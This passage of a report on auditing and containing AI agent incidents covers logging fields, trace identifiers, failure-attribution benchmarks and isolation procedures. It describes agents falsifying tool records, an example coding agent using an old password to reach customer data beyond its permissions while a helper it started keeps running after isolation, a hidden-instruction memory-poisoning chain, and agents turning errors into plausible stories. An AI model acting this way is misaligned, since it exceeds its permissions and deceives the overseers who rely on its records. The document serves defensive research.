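| Agents recently contacted | To trace what may have spread | Planner 409 and helper 415, by message. Testing agent 411, which read a file that the coding agent had left in the shared folder |
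| State snapshot | To allow later inspection | Sandbox files and agent memory copied at 14:25, with storage location and a digital fingerprint |
| Human notified | To judge whether someone could have intervened | R. Lind: alert sent 14:02, opened 14:19; had authority to isolate. Database owner told 14:35 |
| Release decision and reason | To check the approval rule | Approved by R. Lind, 16:40. Password replaced, helper stopped, snapshot inspected, no further database access found |

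The times in this record show two problems that a one-line entry would leave out. The operator received an alert four minutes before the agent read the customer data but did not open the alert for 17 minutes, so a faster response could have prevented the crossing. The helper also ran for eight minutes after the order to isolate the coding agent, possibly with a working password, so an auditor knows which part of the database log to check.

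The rule and its version should have their own field because knowing that "policy" blocked an action may not be enough. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety program for agents on personal computers. The program logs whether a policy or a rate limit made each decision. In one test, a broad rule denied a command that the program should have referred to a human. An investigator would need the name of the rule to find that mistake quickly.

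The release should be a new entry linked to the original, so nobody has to overwrite the earlier permissions. The programs that enforce the isolation should also write the record. Agents in the July incident falsified some tool records, so an agent's own account of its conduct is worth keeping only if the record labels it as such.

### Where the entries come from

No single log supplies all twelve fields. Wang and colleagues' survey of research on agent logs distinguishes three levels at which software can record an agent. Execution-level logging follows a whole run and connects its steps, so here it would record the unfinished repair. Invocation-level logging records individual calls to models and tools, such as the database query. Communication-level logging records messages and handoffs between agents or other components, and an operator needs it to find everyone the coding agent contacted.

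The survey found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and the context of a run. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or its permissions. Software can observe a tool call directly, but the permission for that call appears in the log only if something adds it. Many containment rules concern permissions, so by the proposition above, they will often be undecidable even when the logs are otherwise very detailed.

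Where events are logged also affects what a record contains. Most systems that Wang and colleagues examined build logging into the agent's own software, which can identify the agent and the task but may miss activity elsewhere. Others log activity at a boundary, such as a network gateway. AgentSight, for example, monitors an agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the operating system from outside the application. A boundary log can catch actions that the agent's software never reported, but someone then has to match them to an agent and task. Only a few systems combine the two methods. An isolation record needs both, because the network filter can show the refused connection and the harness can show that the agent was looking for a missing package.

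### Blocked attempts, retries and fallbacks

A log of only successful actions can leave out a large part of what a system did. *Springdrift* (2026) reports that safety checks in one agent system made 4,835 decisions over 19 days. They rejected 1,208 proposals and required changes to another 594, so 37% did not go through as proposed. A log of accepted actions would have omitted the rejected proposals and the original form of the changed ones. The developers were still adjusting the checks, and a mature system would probably refuse less.

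*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a design in which a controlling agent decides on every proposed change to the system and writes exactly one log entry for each decision. The entry for a refusal records the condition that the change would have broken. An auditor can then count the decisions without guessing whether missing entries were refusals.

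Retries can also rewrite the history that the agent and its harness rely on. Suppose an operator approves one payment, the agent makes it, and the harness then crashes and returns to a point just before the payment. The agent pays again. Its restored transcript shows one approval and one payment, although it made two payments. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping approvals, counts of completed actions, and a record of each rollback outside the text that the model receives. The container resets in the July incident were a real example of this problem.

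A fallback is a switch to another method after the first one fails. The coding agent tried the internal store, then the public website, then the old password. Each step might look like ordinary problem-solving on its own, but together they show an agent trying progressively less acceptable routes. The entry for each new attempt should therefore identify the failed attempt it replaced. It should also include both the result and the error code. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which agents recovered worst from tools that returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code. A log with only error codes would have shown those calls as successes.

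### Telling silence from a gap

The coding agent's log should show almost nothing between 14:23 and 16:40 because the agent was isolated, but it would look much the same if the logging program had crashed. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of phase coverage does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase but treat the problem as unsolved.

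With such markers, a start without an end means either that the isolation is still in force or that recording failed before the isolation ended. A regular "still running" signal, called a heartbeat, can distinguish these cases. If the program enforcing the isolation sends one every minute, an auditor should find 137 of them between the order and the release. If all of them arrive and report no connection attempts, that is good evidence that nothing happened. If 13 in a row are missing, the auditor knows which minutes to check against other logs.

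Heartbeats do not reveal the loss of individual entries. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, two programs writing to the same log at once silently lost 9.66% of their records, and eight programs lost 31.32%. Agents working in parallel could easily write to a log in this way. The log reader also skipped damaged lines without warning unless it was set to count them. If each program numbers its own entries, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking related records by shared identifiers so an auditor can see which ones are missing.

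Numbering and linking entries does not help with an event that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain, which links entries so that later edits can be detected, exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected because a chain can protect only the entries it receives. At least one recorder therefore has to be outside the control of the agent and its harness, as the network filter is in the invoicing example.

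### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed government advice on securing agents is probably the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a unified log of all exchanges between agents, readable records of tool calls and their results, and logs of changes to identities and privileges. When one agent delegates authority to another, the system should record the chain of grants. Agents should not be able to write to logs, and a human should approve any request to delete them. The guidance also prioritizes reviewing cases where a safeguard triggered or a human reviewer denied an action, which requires the system to log them.

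Following these recommendations would fill many of the fields in the isolation record, but the guidance does not list the fields or recommend heartbeats. The closest it comes to heartbeats is a recommendation to compare the register of approved agents periodically with the agents actually running. Such a comparison could have found the helper, though perhaps not within eight minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agent logs are large and often repetitive. They recommend reducing storage use without losing critical information, but leave operators to decide what is critical.

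NIST is preparing more specific US guidance. In January, it planned to publish a volume of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, in a series due for completion in 2027, according to its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

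Reid and colleagues go further on identity in their framework for the Australian government. They call for a named person accountable for every running instance of an agent, and a separate identifier for each instance so that an auditor can distinguish the coding agent from a helper that uses the same model. The record of a handoff should include its objective, sender, recipient, delegated task and relevant context in human-readable form. They also propose testing the records by giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs, asking them to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have intervened, and measuring how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

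## Tracing a failure across several agents

A separate identifier for each instance lets an auditor distinguish the coding agent from its helper, but it does not show that both were working on the same invoicing repair. Their records also need a shared task identifier and a link from each step to its parent. The planner creates the task identifier when the employee's request arrives and passes it on with every delegation. Each agent's harness then attaches the identifier to everything it logs.

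| Step | What happened | Task | Agent instance | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner accepts the repair request | R-77 | 409 | (none) |
| 2 | Coding agent begins the edit | R-77 | 412 | Step 1 |
| 3 | Helper begins searching the code | R-77 | 415 | Step 2 |
| 4 | Helper logs in to the customer database | R-77 | 415 | Step 3 |

Software can collect these entries from the three agents' logs by searching for R-77, then follow the "started by" links from the database login back to the planner. If the coding agent starts the helper without passing on R-77, an investigator has to guess from times and file names where the login belongs. Each instance also has to keep the same number for as long as it runs. If the harness restarts the coding agent after a crash, the new instance needs its own number and a link to the old instance.

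### The common standard and its gaps

Ordinary web services already pass identifiers along in this way, using the `traceparent` header defined by the W3C Trace Context standard. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, defines the structure of the traces themselves, which consist of timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI set the names for details recorded in a span, such as the model's provider, the type of operation and the number of tokens used. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), the conventions now cover agents, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Their overall status is still "Development", so the names may change.

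Systems that use the standard may not pass trace identifiers between agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system with five agents that record their model and tool calls using software built on OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining several logs afterwards. Passing the trace identifiers over A2A, the protocol that carries messages between the agents, would link the logs directly.

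A complete trace may still not show whose authority an agent was using. Suppose the coding agent has two jobs, a data clean-up that gives it access to customer data and an invoicing repair that does not. A query to the customer database looks the same under either job. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) raises this problem of different delegations leaving identical records. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving each grant of authority its own lasting identifier, separate from the trace, because an agent may use a permission granted on Monday in a new task on Thursday. OpenTelemetry can carry such an identifier but does not define one, and it has no standard way to record that one grant came from another.

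### When clocks disagree

Sorting the joined records by time can put them in the wrong order. For example, if the coding agent asks the testing agent to fetch customer records, and the clock on the testing agent's machine is four seconds slow, the fetch can appear before the request.

| Event | True time | Time in the log | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent sends the request | 14:05:10 | 14:05:10 | 7 |
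| Testing agent receives it | 14:05:11 | 14:05:07 | 8 |
| Testing agent queries the database | 14:05:12 | 14:05:08 | 9 |

According to the logged times, the request arrived three seconds before it was sent. The query also appears to come before the request, so an investigator could conclude that the testing agent read the records on its own initiative.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a remedy in 1978, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Each agent has a counter, which works as follows:

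1. Before each event, the agent adds 1 to its counter and logs the event with the new value.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches the counter's value.
3. When it receives a message, it takes the larger of its own value and the attached one, adds 1, and logs the receipt with the result.

In the example, the coding agent's counter was at 6, so it logs the request as 7. The testing agent's counter was at 3. It takes the larger of 3 and 7, adds 1 and logs the receipt as 8. It then logs its query as 9. Sorting by counter puts these records in the correct order even if the agents' clocks are wrong.

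The rule guarantees that an event has a smaller number than any event it could have influenced. But a smaller number doesn't prove influence, so an event numbered 5 on the planner may have nothing to do with the query numbered 9. A list of counters, one for each agent, can show that two events were independent, but the list grows with the number of agents and becomes awkward with hundreds. Counters also don't measure elapsed time, so an auditor still needs clock times to judge whether an operator could have intervened.

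The same rule can cover shared files if the harness stores the writer's counter with each file and treats reading the file as receiving a message. This could have preserved the order of cause and effect on the OpenAI agents' message board, where the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The harness has to keep the counter, because an agent that controlled it could set it to any value.

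### Which transfers of state need a record

Identifiers and counters connect the steps but do not show what happened to the information between them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* looks at where an agent's information is stored: the text currently in front of the model, the session history, the long-term memory, and the outside environment. It identifies eight kinds of transfer between these stores or between agents, and proposes a record for each. A transfer can go wrong by letting in unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring an earlier state incompletely. Four of the eight kinds are especially easy to miss in a log of messages and tool calls.

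| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A fault spreads to another agent, or that agent receives too much authority | The task, the permissions passed on, the source of the information and the result returned |
| Memory write | The agent stores planted or unverified content and later treats it as fact | Where the content came from, how far to trust it, who wrote it and whether anything verified it |
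| Shortening of context | The summary drops one of the user's instructions | The instructions kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript |
| Rollback | Files return to an earlier state but other stores do not | The restored versions of files, transcript and memory, the model server's session, and any effects already committed |

In one test that the paper cites, shortening the context preserved an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, the model server kept its internal state from an abandoned attempt, which changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

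The paper combines these faults in a five-step chain:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The page is so long that the harness shortens the context, and the summary drops a user's constraint.
3. The agent saves content from the page to its memory.
4. In a later session, the agent retrieves that memory and takes a prohibited action.
5. The harness restores the files, but the model server keeps its internal state from the session.

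A log of tool calls would show the prohibited action in one session and the web page in another, without connecting them. With a record of each transfer, an auditor can trace the action back to the retrieved memory, then to the moment the agent saved it, and then to the web page. The shortening record shows which constraint disappeared, and the rollback record shows that nobody reset the server.

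The researchers tested their records on 240 controlled runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Working backwards through the transfer records identified the exact faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. OpenTelemetry-style spans identified it in 10.8%, and a log of tool calls alone in 16.7%. Removing the fields that show where information came from cut the transfer records' success rate from 98.3% to 48.3%, the largest drop from removing any group of fields. The test favours the method, because the researchers planted six kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose. Still, it suggests that a missing field can seriously weaken an investigation, even when the analysis is good.

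### Where the trace stops

Identifiers are useful only if everyone passes them on. When an agent calls another company's agent, the receiving company may drop the identifier, start a new trace or refuse to share its records. An identifier from outside may also be false, since any caller can copy or invent one. It is probably safest for the receiving company to create its own identifier and record the caller's beside it. Each company then has its own trace, and they can match the two later if they cooperate. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no shared identifier in July 2026, so they connected their records through stolen credentials and the network name of a server.

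An outside service such as a public file host breaks the trace as the shared folder does, because it does not pass the uploader's identifier to whoever downloads the file. The harness can partly repair this by recording each file's address, version and digital fingerprint whenever an agent writes or reads it. An investigator can then join traces whose fingerprints match, unless an agent changed the file between the write and the read or reached the service by a route the harness does not log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists such unlogged channels as an open problem.

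### Defining the step that caused a failure

Once the records form a single trace, someone still has to find the step that caused the failure. That step is usually defined as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state this formally. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τₜ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adapt. The decisive step is then

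t* = min { t : Z(τₜ) = 0 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

The decisive step is often not the one where the error becomes visible. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The misreading is the decisive step because correcting it would have made the run succeed.

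In TraceElephant, the benchmark that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced, the task is instead to find the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it. Suppose the coding agent makes a faulty edit and the testing agent approves it without running the tests. The coding agent is at fault under Who&When's definition, because a correct edit would have led to success, but the testing agent is at fault under TraceElephant's. Developers following different definitions would therefore repair different components.

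TraceElephant's formal version requires every possible continuation to fail. Taken literally, this is very strict because a later agent might notice almost any mistake by luck. In practice, the annotators had to judge which component was responsible for catching each mistake. Their independent first-round labels agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

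Some of the remaining disagreement may come from asking which single step caused a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that for many failures this question has no single correct answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) annotated 95 failed multi-agent runs and found that faults often entered before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive.

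A more basic difficulty is that a containment event can occur during a task that succeeds. If the coding agent finishes the invoicing repair after reading customer records with an old password, Z is 0 and there is no failure to attribute. An investigator has to count the crossing itself as the failure. Even then, the answer can only be a step by one of the agents, never the programmer who left the password in the settings file.

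### What full traces add

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs, drawn from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, while Magentic-One has an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists. SWE-Agent is a single agent for software engineering, but the benchmark treats its planning and tool use as separate components. SWE-Agent accounts for 44 of the failures, so a fifth of the benchmark comes from a system that is not multi-agent in the ordinary sense.

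The main test used an analysis agent that could search a trace and open individual steps. The researchers then removed parts of the record to see how much the agent depended on them.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata (the agents' prompts, tools and system design) | 57% | 23% |
| Without each agent's inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

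An investigator needs a record of each agent's inputs to tell whether the agent misread a correct result or received a wrong one. A list of outputs shows only the order in which the agents acted. The researchers judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. Even so, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) used TraceElephant's runs but discarded the recorded inputs to match Who&When's format.

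The scores in the table come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the analysis agent had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its scores with the full trace fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. Someone investigating a real incident may not have the answer. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, but all six models are old by late-2026 standards.

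Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The analysis agent identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third, probably because a bad plan may show no effect until much later. Step accuracy rose from 30% to 33% when the analysis agent could correct a suspected step and re-run the system to watch the next three.

### Has the step-level problem eased?

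Researchers have mostly tested newer methods on Who&When, so its scores allow comparison over the longest period. The benchmark contains 126 short runs, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 long ones, averaging about 52. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that the original step accuracy was 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones.

Several methods from 2026 first rebuild the log as a graph. CHIEF, introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), divides a run into subtasks and searches backwards through those that went wrong. EMFA, from Liao and colleagues, traces how errors spread and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. BLADE, from Guo and colleagues, checks whether each agent used the information it received correctly. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution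 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets a model explore a graph of the run and check the original log as needed. By contrast, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models what caused the failure.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |
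| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Influence graph, with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

These scores are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different models and did not all test on the same runs. Liao and colleagues report 45.6% for CHIEF on the short runs instead of 52.0%, possibly because they compared methods that did not receive the correct answer. The long-run scores from Zheng and colleagues imply a test set of just 28 runs, so 39.3% means 11 correct answers.

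The more elaborate methods do only slightly better than asking a recent model directly on the short runs, and apparently no better on the long ones. Much of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from better models. Using a model's internal activity may improve results further, at least with small models. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model, and these picked the right step in 29% of the long runs, compared with at most 7% for the model's own answers.

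An investigator may only need to know roughly where to look. Across both kinds of run, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method found the exact step in 52.7% of cases, against 17.9% for the same model given the whole log and asked directly. When answers up to three steps off in either direction counted as correct, the scores were 71.7% and 68.5%. With another model, asking directly scored higher than DeFA on this measure. The measure is fairly lenient, though, because a seven-step window covers most of a nine-step run.

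Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with artificial errors. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the correct answer much more certain but may make the error easier to spot. DeFA reached 80.3% on a sample of these runs. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model that reached 90.9% on Who&When Pro. The same kind of model, trained and tested on TraceElephant's natural failures, found the right step in only 27.1% of cases.

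Some of the artificial runs contain clues to the answer. Guo and colleagues examined 811 Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro and found that in 636, the inserted error was the only event that did not match the system's progress ledger. They removed such clues before testing, but a method tested with the clues left in could score well by comparing two fields.

Other tests also suggest that recognising a fault is easier than locating it. In 1,354 runs with inserted faults, *VERSE* (2026) included the right kind of fault among its candidates 98.7% of the time but identified the exact step in only 36.9% of runs. On 208 failed runs with human labels, its first choice matched a labelled step in 22.6%.

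Analysis has also become more efficient. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the language model's reasoning with a small trained network, which took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used records of handoffs to choose which steps a model reads closely. It used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate rival in each test and was slightly more accurate. The token savings matter for long records, such as those in its second benchmark, which average 156 steps.

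The step-level problem has eased considerably since 2025 but is far from solved. On short runs, the best methods now find the right step about half the time, up from about a quarter for the original methods. On long runs and TraceElephant's natural failures, they find it roughly 30% to 40% of the time. They can suggest where a person should start reading, but they aren't reliable enough to settle who was responsible.

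### Tracing an attack to its entry point

After an attack, investigators want to know where malicious content first entered the system. The component that let it in may have worked as designed, so finding the entry point doesn't necessarily show which agent made a mistake.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that researches questions and writes reports. A user received a report containing false information. From the log, an analyst could rule out that the model had made the information up or taken it from manipulated web pages, so the likely cause was a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base. But the log recorded only broad activities such as planning and searching, not the individual function calls in the code. The code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside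 content, and clues from the log narrowed these only to 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

The tool, Origin, groups parts of the program's code by the kind of information source they use, such as the web or an internal knowledge base. It then traces how data moves through the code, so an analyst can find the calls that read from the knowledge base and lead to the damaged report. In eight attacks on five programs, analysts using Origin found the correct entry point every time. If the program logged the details of that call, the analyst can tell the user which file to remove; otherwise, the analyst can tell the developers where to add a log entry.

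Eight cases are too few to establish a success rate. Origin also needs the program's source code and some labels from its developers, and it covers only programs whose code sets the order of activities. That excludes agents that choose their own next action, such as the agents in the July incident and the coding agent in the invoicing example. For those agents, investigators would have to rely more on records of where each piece of information came from, like the ones for state transfers.

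### Failures that raise no error

All of these methods start from a run that someone already knows has failed. In tests for *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating multi-agent systems, however, 75% of failures occurred in runs that finished normally, and the error became apparent only when someone inspected the output. An operator who watched only for crashes and error codes would have missed these failures.

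Automated tests can miss these failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. In the multi-agent systems, a security measure that one agent omitted could stay missing through all the later stages, because nothing in the record showed that it should have been there.

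A language model can also hide an error in its own account of what happened. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests. Wu considers failures most dangerous when the model turned an error into a fluent, plausible story and sent it to the user. The study covers a single system, so it does not show how common this is elsewhere, but it does give a practical reason to log a tool's raw result alongside the agent's account of it.

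Agents can notice an error without removing its effects. In most of the 95 failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the run contained unused evidence that could have stopped the failure. In about a third of the runs, the fault was detected, but the response did not remove the bad information or the altered files that the fault had left behind.

Investigators need the intermediate versions of an agent's work as well as the finished result. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of software repairs that passed their tests but left a vulnerability in place. The mistake rarely began at the edit itself, and reviewers disagreed most about its origin when the trace preserved only the final file.

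## Isolating and restarting agents without losing the evidence

Containing an agent can destroy the intermediate versions of its work that investigators need. If an operator resets the coding agent's sandbox to stop it, the agent can do no more harm, but the reset also deletes its half-edited files, its memory and the text it was working from. Nobody can then find out why it tried the old password or what else it had prepared.

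An isolation has roughly six steps, and each offers information that is hard to reconstruct later.

| Step | Available only then | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The text in front of the model, the detector's score, requests in progress | The harness builds new text for the next request |
| Decision | What the operator could see, and the options they rejected | The display refreshes, and the operator's memory adapts to the outcome |
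| Cutting messages and credentials | Live permissions, open connections, undelivered messages | Revocation removes the permissions, and queues expire |
| Notice to dependent agents | Which agents were waiting, and what they had already used | The agents retry, switch to a fallback or finish |
| Repair or restart | The faulty files, memory and instructions | The repair overwrites them |
| Release | The checks the agent passed, and any remaining doubts | The agent resumes work and its state changes |

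Some evidence disappears before anyone can react. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish. The memory of the AI chips disappears first, and they consider recovering it largely aspirational. The context window, which is all the text the model receives for one request, is second. It usually disappears with the request unless the serving software saves it. A snapshot taken during isolation can't recover what the agent read ten requests earlier, so the harness has to save that text throughout the run.

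The model's weights and training data last longest but usually stay with the developer. If a company rents its model, the provider may also update it before the investigation begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it, which they say investigators still lack.

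### Saving state before changing it

Resetting an agent erases its working state and can also erase part of its transcript, as happened at OpenAI. A rollback restores good files by overwriting the bad ones, including any the agent planted for later use. Deleting a credential may also delete the list of what it allowed. Clearing a shared folder protects other agents but removes the evidence of what they may have read there.

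*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an automated procedure that avoids some of these losses. The procedure first copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage. It then blocks the agent's credentials by attaching a rule that denies every request, but keeps the account for investigators. Finally, it notifies dependent workflows, which switch to a safe fallback. AWS also warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions.

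For several agents that share a folder, a fuller order would be:

1. Pause the agent and every helper it started, without ending their processes.
2. Copy their memory, files, pending operations and current permissions to storage they cannot reach.
3. Copy the shared folder and the record of who read each file.
4. Block the credentials but keep the accounts.
5. Notify dependent agents and record what each had already received.
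6. Check from outside that the work has stopped.
7. Repair or restart from a copy, and keep the original.

### Snapshot first or network first?

An agent can do more damage while the operator saves its state. If the coding agent were reading 50 customer records a second, it would read another 3,000 during a one-minute snapshot. Files may also change during the copying, so the snapshot could combine versions that never existed at the same time.

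Cutting the network first immediately stops the agent from reading data over it, but requests in progress fail and late replies never arrive. The agent also receives errors and may respond by trying another route or deleting files. Most of this loss is avoidable, because a network filter outside the sandbox can log each request it blocks, and the agent's memory remains available as long as nobody ends its process.

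AWS puts the snapshot first but gives no measurements to support this. Cutting the network first seems better whenever an agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, as in the invoicing example, where the operator cut the connections at 14:24 and copied the agent's state at 14:25. Taking the snapshot first makes more sense for a testing agent that is only repeating a test, since a sudden cut could break other work. Pausing the agent offers most of the benefits of both, but it does not stop jobs the agent has already passed to other machines.

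The snapshot may also be a small part of the total delay. OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping runs after the alert of 19 July, so an extra minute for a snapshot would have mattered little.

### Confirming that the agent has stopped

A command to stop an agent system may not stop all of its actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls of six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small programs with no AI model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. In all five frameworks that can pause for human approval before an action, the pause held back only one branch of the work. An action running in parallel still took effect, so a human who then rejected the plan was too late to prevent it. Some actions also finished after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

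In tests of real models on unmodified frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This did not happen on more natural tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time, but operators can't count on models doing that during an incident.

An agent's work can continue elsewhere even after a confirmed stop on one machine. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A remote worker still completes a reservation because a message was already in a queue. The proposed protocol requires each outside service to install a barrier against the old authority, and it accounts for every message in transit. It then reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never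 counts a timeout as success. In the paper's tests, runs with only a cancellation accepted a late action, while runs with the barrier rejected it.

The coding agent's status should have been "indeterminate" until someone had checked for helpers. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends leaving that check to an independent verifier and warns that stopping an agent could trigger further activity. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

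### AIR: an agent that repairs its own incident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) puts detection, containment and recovery inside a single agent's working loop. A person or a model writes each incident rule, which names a tool, describes an incident in plain language and sets out a repair. After using that tool, the agent checks whether the description fits the current state of its environment. If so, it carries out the repair, ends the task and writes a second rule that blocks similar plans in future.

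The researchers gave GPT-5 agents tasks designed to cause harm and judged the results by hand. The totals below add up their results by risk category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective rule against recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 repairable | 535 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

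The researchers had written the incident rules from descriptions of the same risks, which probably helped. In 18 of the 25 categories for the coding agent, no repair could undo the harm, for example after the agent had read a sensitive file. Detection took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repair took another 11 to 26 seconds.

The repair can destroy evidence. Under one sample rule, an agent that has copied a sensitive file to an unprotected folder must delete the copy. This limits exposure but also erases the copy's location and timestamps. The harness could move the copy to protected storage instead. A more serious limitation is that the suspect agent does both the checking and the repair. That may work for honest mistakes, but an agent trying to evade its limits could report that it found no incident.

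AIR gives a reviewer two short, readable rules, one describing the incident and one describing the plans to block. In the sample, the blocking rule covers any copying from system directories to user folders, which is much broader than the incident. The reviewer could notice this and narrow the rule before it blocks ordinary work.

### INFA-Guard and PropGuard: finding the source among many agents

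An operator of several agents first has to know which ones to repair. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers, whose instructions, memory or tools someone has corrupted, from infected agents, which attackers have persuaded through messages. Infected agents keep spreading false information after the attackers are gone. In one experiment, leaving infected agents in place raised the attacks' success by 11% for poisoned memories and 30% for corrupted tools.

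INFA-Guard uses a small neural network to track how each agent's messages change from round to round. The network gives every agent one probability of being an attacker and another of being infected. INFA-Guard then replaces an attacker's model, role, memory and tools with those of the least suspicious healthy agent, and a language model removes harmful content from the infected agents' replies. The replacement overwrites the poisoned memory, so an operator who wants to know how the attack worked must copy that memory first. The probabilities show which agents the system flagged but little about why.

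INFA-Guard also assumes that infection comes from a neighbour in the message network. An agent infected through a shared folder may have no suspicious neighbour, so the method may reclassify it as healthy or flag the wrong agent.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the path an infection took through a run. A quick scoring model picks the three most suspicious points, and a trained language model explores the messages, memories and tool results connected to them. PropGuard then checks which steps were harmful and treats the earliest of them as the sources. It repairs the sources and re-runs everything that depended on them.

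Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents connected at random. The figures are the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, on commonsense questions | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
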